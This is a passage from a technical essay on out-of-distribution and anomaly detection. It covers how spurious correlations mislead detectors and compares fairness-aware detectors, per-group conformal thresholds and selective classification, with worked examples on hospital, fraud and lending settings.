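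One correlation can cause both misses and false alarms. In a small example, two numbers describe each photograph. The first is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird, and the second is 1.5 for a water background and −1.5 for a land background. If 90% of waterbirds are on water, the centre of the waterbird class is at (1, 1.2). An empty lake, at (0, 1.5), is about 1.0 units from that centre. A waterbird on land, at (1, −1.5), is 2.7 units from it and 2.0 from the centre of the landbird class. A detector that measures distance to the nearest class centre gives the waterbird on land about twice the score of the empty lake, so no threshold can accept the bird and flag the lake.

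More photographs in the same proportions would not move the centre. Confidence scores fail in the same way, because the classifier labels the lake a waterbird with high confidence based on the water, but has lower confidence about the bird on land, where the evidence conflicts.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address this with SPROD, a method that gives each class several centres. SPROD first scales the image features to equal length, averages them within each class, and assigns every training image to the class with the nearest average. Within each class, it then separates the images it classified correctly from those it assigned to another class, and computes a centre for each set. Finally, it reassigns every image to the nearest centre within its own class and recalculates the centres. A new image's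 score is its distance to the nearest centre of any class.

In the example, SPROD would assign the waterbirds on land to the landbird class, detect the mistake from their labels, and give them their own centre. Both kinds of waterbird would then be at distance 0, and the lake would still be 1.0 from the nearest centre. The method does not need background labels or examples of foreign images. But it creates a new centre only if the first step misclassifies some members of the group. If the background values were 1 and −1, the waterbirds on land would be closer to the correct class, and SPROD would leave them with the other waterbirds. They would still be 1.8 units from the centre, compared with 1.0 for the lake.

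Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five datasets, using foreign images that share spurious features with the valid ones. The table gives the AUROC for SPROD and four of the others.

| Score | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour | City and country cars | Animals | ImageNet categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROD | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.850 |
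| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.986 | 0.545 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 | 0.578 | 0.918 | 0.629 | 0.584 | 0.722 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.623 | 0.460 | 0.385 | 0.797 | 0.831 | 0.619 |
| Energy | 0.620 | 0.454 | 0.384 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.613 |

On the cars, softmax confidence and energy rated foreign images, which showed only a typical background or object, as more ordinary than valid ones. On the birds, nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well as SPROD, as expected, because a waterbird on land needs only a few similar birds among its neighbours to be rated as ordinary. No method worked well on the celebrities, where the classes were hair colours, the spurious feature was gender and the foreign images showed bald men.

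Zohrabi and colleagues then turned SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities, keeping the same features and centres. Detection became much worse on datasets with two classes and only slightly worse on those with many. This suggests that confidence scores are weak in large part because they force each image into one of the known classes, which distorts the score most when there are only two.

Strengthening the correlation between bird and background from 50% to 90% generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on outputs. Training the network further on the bird photographs also tended to make detection worse. A hospital that adapts a general image model to its own patients could therefore weaken a detector that uses the model's features.

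The gains are clearest for foreign inputs that look familiar. The AUROCs pool all valid images, so they don't show how many false alarms fell on unusual combinations such as waterbirds on land. SPROD's false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate still averaged 49%, compared with 58% for nearest-neighbour distance.

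## Ways to reduce unequal errors, and their costs

Whether an unequal flag rate needs fixing depends on what happens to people after a flag. When a flag can lead to a police stop, flagging fewer members of a minority would spare them needless stops. In medicine, fewer flags could leave minority patients with predictions that are probably wrong.

### Should a detector flag rare but valid people?

Shekhar and colleagues argue that detectors used to choose whom the police stop and search, or which insurance claims an analyst audits, should not flag people for being rare. Belonging to a small group is not evidence of crime or fraud, so extra flags on that group are unjust. They are also wasteful, because an investigator with limited time who checks more of the minority must check less of the majority. If the findings then become training labels, the next model will predict more offending in that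 group, partly because investigators checked it more.

The argument is much weaker when a flag means the model may be unreliable. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models tend to be less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs. If a hospital's model is often wrong about patients under 30, suppressing flags on those patients removes the warning without fixing the errors.

When a flag burdens innocent people, the natural goal is equal false-alarm rates, but when it protects patients from bad predictions, the goal is equal accuracy among the predictions doctors still receive. This can require very unequal flag rates. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of patients under 30 and 5% of older patients, and the detector flags 5% of each group. Even if every flag falls on an error, the model is still wrong about 15 of every 95 unflagged young patients (16%) and none of the unflagged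 older ones. To match that accuracy for young patients, the detector would have to flag at least 20% of them.

### Why equal flag rates mislead

Many methods nevertheless aim for equal flag rates, partly because measuring them doesn't require knowing which flags were right. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this point about decisions whose outcomes become known only for some people. For example, a fraud team that investigates only flagged claims never learns how many frauds it missed in each group.

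The measure misleads when outlier rates differ between groups. Equal flag rates then force false alarms in the group with fewer outliers and misses in the other, as in Ding and colleagues' simulation. Equal flag rates also distort what investigators learn. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people contain 20 and 80 fraudsters, and a detector that ranks everyone perfectly flags 50 people in each. The investigators find 20 fraudsters in the first group and 50 in the second, so fraud appears 2.5 times as common in the second group when it is actually four times as common.

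Shekhar and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If a detector flags both groups at the same rate and does better than random selection, then in at least one group, outliers must be more common among flagged members than in the group as a whole. Flagged cases are therefore a poor sample for estimating how common outliers are. A useless detector can also flag both groups at the same rate, for example by picking 5% of each at random.

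### FairOD's three training terms

FairOD, the method of Shekhar and colleagues, tries to equalise flag rates without becoming useless in this way. It trains an autoencoder to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)\,\lvert\text{corr}(s,g)\rvert+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the correlation between the score s and group membership g. The third penalises changes to a plain autoencoder's ranking of people within each group, with most weight on the top of the ranking. The weights α and γ set the relative importance of the terms. FairOD needs group labels during training but not when it scores a new person.

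The ranking term assumes that the plain autoencoder already ranks each group well. If the autoencoder ranks young patients badly, the term pushes FairOD toward the same bad ranking.

Removing the correlation does not guarantee equal flag rates either. With two groups, zero correlation means only that their average scores are equal. Suppose everyone in one group scores 1, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 2. The correlation is zero, but a threshold of 1.5 flags half of the second group and nobody in the first.

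In Shekhar and colleagues' own tests on four real and two simulated datasets, FairOD brought flag rates close to equality, with an AUROC similar to the plain autoencoder's. Later comparisons were less favourable. Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested it on four datasets in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024), and its AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.505 on all of them. On one set of handwritten digits, it flagged about an eighth of the images and caught about an eighth of the outliers, as random flagging would.

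### Learning features that groups share

Wu, Zheng and colleagues designed their own method for groups of very different sizes. It compares images by the similarity of their features inside the network, and adds this term to an autoencoder's loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\bar s_{AB}}{\bar s_{AA}+\bar s_{BB}}$$

Here $\bar s_{AB}$ is the average similarity between members of different groups, and the other two are the average similarities within each group. Minimising the term pulls the groups together and spreads out the members of each, which stops the network from giving everyone the same features.

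The method also changes how much each group counts in the reconstruction error. For each group, it measures how much lower the network's total error is than that of a crude baseline that produces the same reconstruction for every member. If the network's error is 80 units lower for the larger group and 20 units lower for the smaller group, the smaller group gets 80% of the weight in the next step.

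The handwritten digit images came from two sources, which served as the groups. On these images, the method caught 67% of outliers, and its detection rates for the two groups differed by 3.7 percentage points. The best detector without a fairness term caught 65%, and its rates differed by 41 percentage points.

The results on data about people were weaker. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records in which the "outliers" are people who reoffended, the AUROC was 0.62. On celebrity data, the method flagged about a tenth of the people and caught 12% of the outliers, little better than chance.

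Catching equal shares of outliers from each group also does not equalise false alarms. In a digits example from Wu, Zheng and colleagues, the method flagged 144 ordinary images from the smaller group and 179 from the larger, giving false-alarm rates of about 9% and under 3%.

### Projecting every group onto the same distribution

*Fairness-Aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* presents a different method with the same name as Wu, Zheng and colleagues' method, FairAD. It trains a network h to map the valid records of every group onto one simple, compact distribution Z, and a second network g to rebuild the original records:

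$$\min_{h,g}\ \sum_{s}\text{Sinkhorn}\bigl(h(X_s),Z\bigr)+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-g(h(x_i))\rVert^2$$

The Sinkhorn distance measures roughly how far one set of points would have to move to match another. A record's score is its distance from the centre after the mapping. If the mapping is perfect, the same share of each group's valid records lies beyond any given distance, so the groups have equal false-alarm rates at every threshold.

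Equal miss rates require a further assumption about outliers. The paper argues that training a detector only on valid data guarantees nothing about how it will treat outliers from different groups. It therefore assumes that outliers resemble altered versions of valid records, so that what the network learns from valid data also applies to them. This assumption fits a gradually failing machine better than a new disease.

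The experiments compared the method on six datasets with several others, including FairOD, Deep Fair SVDD and CFAD, which are all trained to treat groups equally. Deep Fair SVDD, from *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), trains a second network to predict each person's group from the detector's features, and trains the detector so that these predictions fail. CFAD, from *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Anomaly Detection* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is designed to give each person the result they would have had as a member of the other group.

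The table shows results on the Adult census data, with men and women as the groups and high earners as the outliers. The gap is the difference between the two groups' false-alarm rates, averaged over all thresholds.

| Detector | AUROC, equal groups | Gap, equal groups | AUROC, 80% men | Gap, 80% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.581 | 26.5 points | 0.591 | 25.2 points |
| Deep SVDD | 0.605 | 7.1 points | 0.610 | 19.4 points |
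| FairOD | 0.706 | 11.8 points | 0.583 | 6.3 points |
| Deep Fair SVDD | 0.625 | 2.2 points | 0.602 | 6.9 points |
| CFAD | 0.669 | 6.1 points | 0.603 | 23.4 points |
| Projection (FairAD) | 0.721 | 1.6 points | 0.693 | 1.9 points |

The projection method did best on both measures here, and its gap barely changed when women became scarce. But a gap averaged over all thresholds can hide a large difference at the threshold in use. On COMPAS with equal groups, the method's average gap was only 4.2 points, but with the threshold at the 95th percentile of training scores, it flagged valid members of one racial group at 57% of the rate for the other.

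The loss in accuracy is clearest in a second version of the method, which has a separate term for matching the groups' scores. Removing that term raised AUROC by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The largest increase was on the Adult data with 80% men, where the gap also grew from 1.5 to 9.3 points.

The conflict between equal flag rates and unequal outlier rates did not arise in these tests, because about half of the test records in every group were outliers. In a hospital, the share of outliers would be far smaller and might differ between groups.

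All these methods also require training data that records each example's group. *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection Through Disentanglement* (Chang, 2025) presents a partial exception for networks of connected records. Its method limits the correlation between the score and a predicted group.

None of these methods makes the hospital's prediction model more accurate. A detector that maps young patients onto the same distribution as everyone else will stop flagging them as unusual, even if those flags were the only warning that the model was trained on too few young patients. The methods are therefore better suited to detecting fraud than to checking whether a model is reliable.

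### Separate thresholds and shrinking samples

A hospital can give each group its own threshold without changing the detector. This controls each group's false-alarm rate on average, but leaves fewer calibration records for setting each threshold. The table shows the effect with 1,000 calibration records and a 5% false-alarm target.

| Equal-sized groups | Records in each | Chance that a given group's rate exceeds 10% | Chance that at least one group's does |
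|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 | 100 | 2% | 21% |
| 25 | 40 | 8% | 88% |
| 50 | 20 | 12% | Over 99% |

The set can therefore serve about ten groups of equal size tolerably well, but real groups are rarely equal. The hospital has 20 calibration records from patients under 30. If it splits them by sex into two groups of ten, each has fewer than the 19 records needed to flag any input, so the detector would miss every foreign input in both. The hospital would need about 1,900 calibration records in total to expect 19 from women under 30, and about 10,000 to expect 100.

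Researchers often leave out groups with small samples. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, had data with nine racial categories but analysed only white and Black patients because many of the other groups were too small.

Calibrating each group separately can work well when the groups are large enough. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicted how brain volumes would change over time. When all participants shared one calibration, the prediction intervals contained the true value less often than intended for Black and Asian participants and for people with mild cognitive impairment. Calibrating by group widened the intervals for those groups and restored the intended coverage.

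Rafe and Das (2026) had less success with separate thresholds in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. They predicted Americans' attitudes to AI on a five-point scale, giving each person a set of likely answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. Their 1,383 calibration records covered 12 combinations of race and education, with between 32 and 355 records each. The gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points with a common threshold and 14.7 with a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds also made the sets slightly larger.

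Much of that gap is probably noise in the test, because the test groups were about as small as the calibration groups. Even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than 10 points. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over 100 random splits, the gap with a common threshold was only 5.6 points. Separate thresholds did not visibly help at these sample sizes, but the study is weak evidence that they made coverage less equal.

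The study also tried a compromise that moves each group's threshold towards the common one:

$$q_g^{\text{reg}}=w_g\,q_g+(1-w_g)\,q,\qquad w_g=\frac{n_g}{n_g+50}$$

A group's own threshold gets 88% of the weight if the group has 355 records and 39% if it has 32. The average gap was 13.3 points, almost the same as with a common threshold, and the sets grew less than with fully separate thresholds. For the hospital's 20 young patients, the weight would be 29%, so if their own threshold were 1.6 and the common one 0.9, the compromise would be 1.1. The false-alarm guarantee no longer applies, and a group whose scores really are different is still flagged too often.

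Another approach pools groups with similar scores. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a version for image classes in which a class with too few examples to join any pool gets the overall threshold. The rarest classes therefore get no special protection. Other methods learn the groups from the data, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that grouping works best when identifiable subgroups capture the differences that matter.

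A hospital could instead keep one threshold and weight the calibration records so that every group counts equally. However, *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) shows that the threshold becomes infinite if the combined weight of groups with no records exceeds the allowed error rate. With 20 groups and a 5% target, two groups without records would be enough to stop a detector from flagging anyone.

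Group thresholds may also be illegal. Shekhar and colleagues considered flagging the same share from the top of each group's ranking, but rejected this because the law in many settings, such as employment, forbids using a protected attribute to make a decision. The law varies by place, however, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists group thresholds among the alternatives that a UK organisation should consider before withholding uncertain predictions.

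### Collecting more data

More records from young patients could improve both the detector and the prediction model, which no other remedy discussed so far does. The hospital would have less reason to flag young patients, because the model would have been trained on more patients like them. It would also avoid having to choose between flagging them needlessly and leaving risks unflagged.

Including more training records from a rare group helps most when a shortage of those records causes the errors, as when a typical young patient has no close neighbours in the training data or an autoencoder was trained mainly on older people's data. On the Adult data, Deep SVDD's gap was 19.4 points with 2,000 women among 10,000 training records and 7.1 points with 6,000 women among 12,000.

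Making the groups equal in size does not always close the gap, though. Local Outlier Factor's gap on the same data stayed at about 26 points, because balancing the groups does not make their records equally spread out. When Wu, Zheng and colleagues tested equal groups on the handwritten digits, the share of outliers caught still differed between the two groups by 17, 40 and 43 percentage points for three detectors with no fairness term. On chest X-rays, Meissen and colleagues found gaps between the sexes even after equalising their shares.

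The hospital could get the extra records by waiting for more patients under 30, but this would be slow because it sees so few of them. Recruiting young patients from other hospitals would be faster, but those hospitals may use different scanners, laboratories and treatments.

Targeted collection also makes the data unrepresentative, which can distort calibration. If the hospital adds young patients to its calibration set until they make up half of it, and they still tend to score highest, the shared threshold rises. The detector then flags fewer patients of every age, including those who are unlike the training data. The hospital can prevent this by using the extra records only for training, or by weighting the calibration records to match its actual mix of patients.

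### When the system withholds its predictions

Passing difficult cases to people can widen the differences in accuracy between groups, even though it seems safer than trying to perfect the detector. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Each model answered only when its confidence was above a threshold.

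When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next-lowest. On celebrity photographs, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy fell as the model withheld more answers, because within that group it was most confident when it was wrong.

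The *margin* explains how this happens. It is the model's confidence when the answer is right, and the negative of that confidence when the answer is wrong. With a confidence threshold of τ, the system answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers incorrectly when it is at most −τ, and withholds its answer when the margin is in between.

Suppose the margins of two groups are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1 and −0.25. The model is right about 84% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the system answers only when the margin is at least 1 in absolute value, accuracy on the answered inputs rises to 96% for the first group but falls to 32% for the second. The system also withholds answers for two-thirds of the second group and less than half of the first.

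One of the five tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold does not catch these errors if the model's confidence is high.

Jones and colleagues got better results from models trained to minimise the error of the worst-performing group. These models had similar accuracy across groups before withholding any predictions, and withholding some then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires group labels during training but not after deployment.

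Deferral rates can also differ for defensible reasons. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly, set to withhold about 20% of predictions. The models withheld 19–22% for every gender category, but 15–18% for pupils in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. The paper does not treat this difference as unfair, because the older pupils' answers were harder to predict. A school that wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each age group.

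*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that withholding low-confidence predictions burdens small groups most. Its alternative withholds a prediction only when the data provide enough evidence to reject both possible answers. A group of nine patients will rarely provide that much evidence, so its members will usually get a prediction. This spares them extra delays but does not make the prediction reliable.

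### Who waits, and who decides

Manual review burdens the people whose cases are sent to it. Sargeant and colleagues discuss loan applicants from groups with sparse credit histories. A system that withholds uncertain predictions sends more of these applicants to a loan officer, so they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy applicants can go through different processes because the lender has less data on one applicant's group.

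Review could still be worthwhile if the officers made better decisions, but Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most lenders' overrides of a model either are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. A few officers recognise when sparse data have misled the model, and outperform it, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance. The balance may be different in medicine because, outside the places where they were developed, the mature medical models described earlier were no more accurate than human practitioners. A doctor's review there might take time without reducing accuracy.

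In UK law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions could fail that test, because less restrictive options exist. They prefer showing every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, which avoids creating two processes.

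A warning that the model is uncertain can give a prejudiced lender a reason to refuse a loan to an applicant the model favours. Sargeant and colleagues made a legal argument and did not test either design, and they say it is still uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. A hospital could test this by comparing doctors' decisions on flagged patients with and without the prediction, separately for young patients and everyone else.
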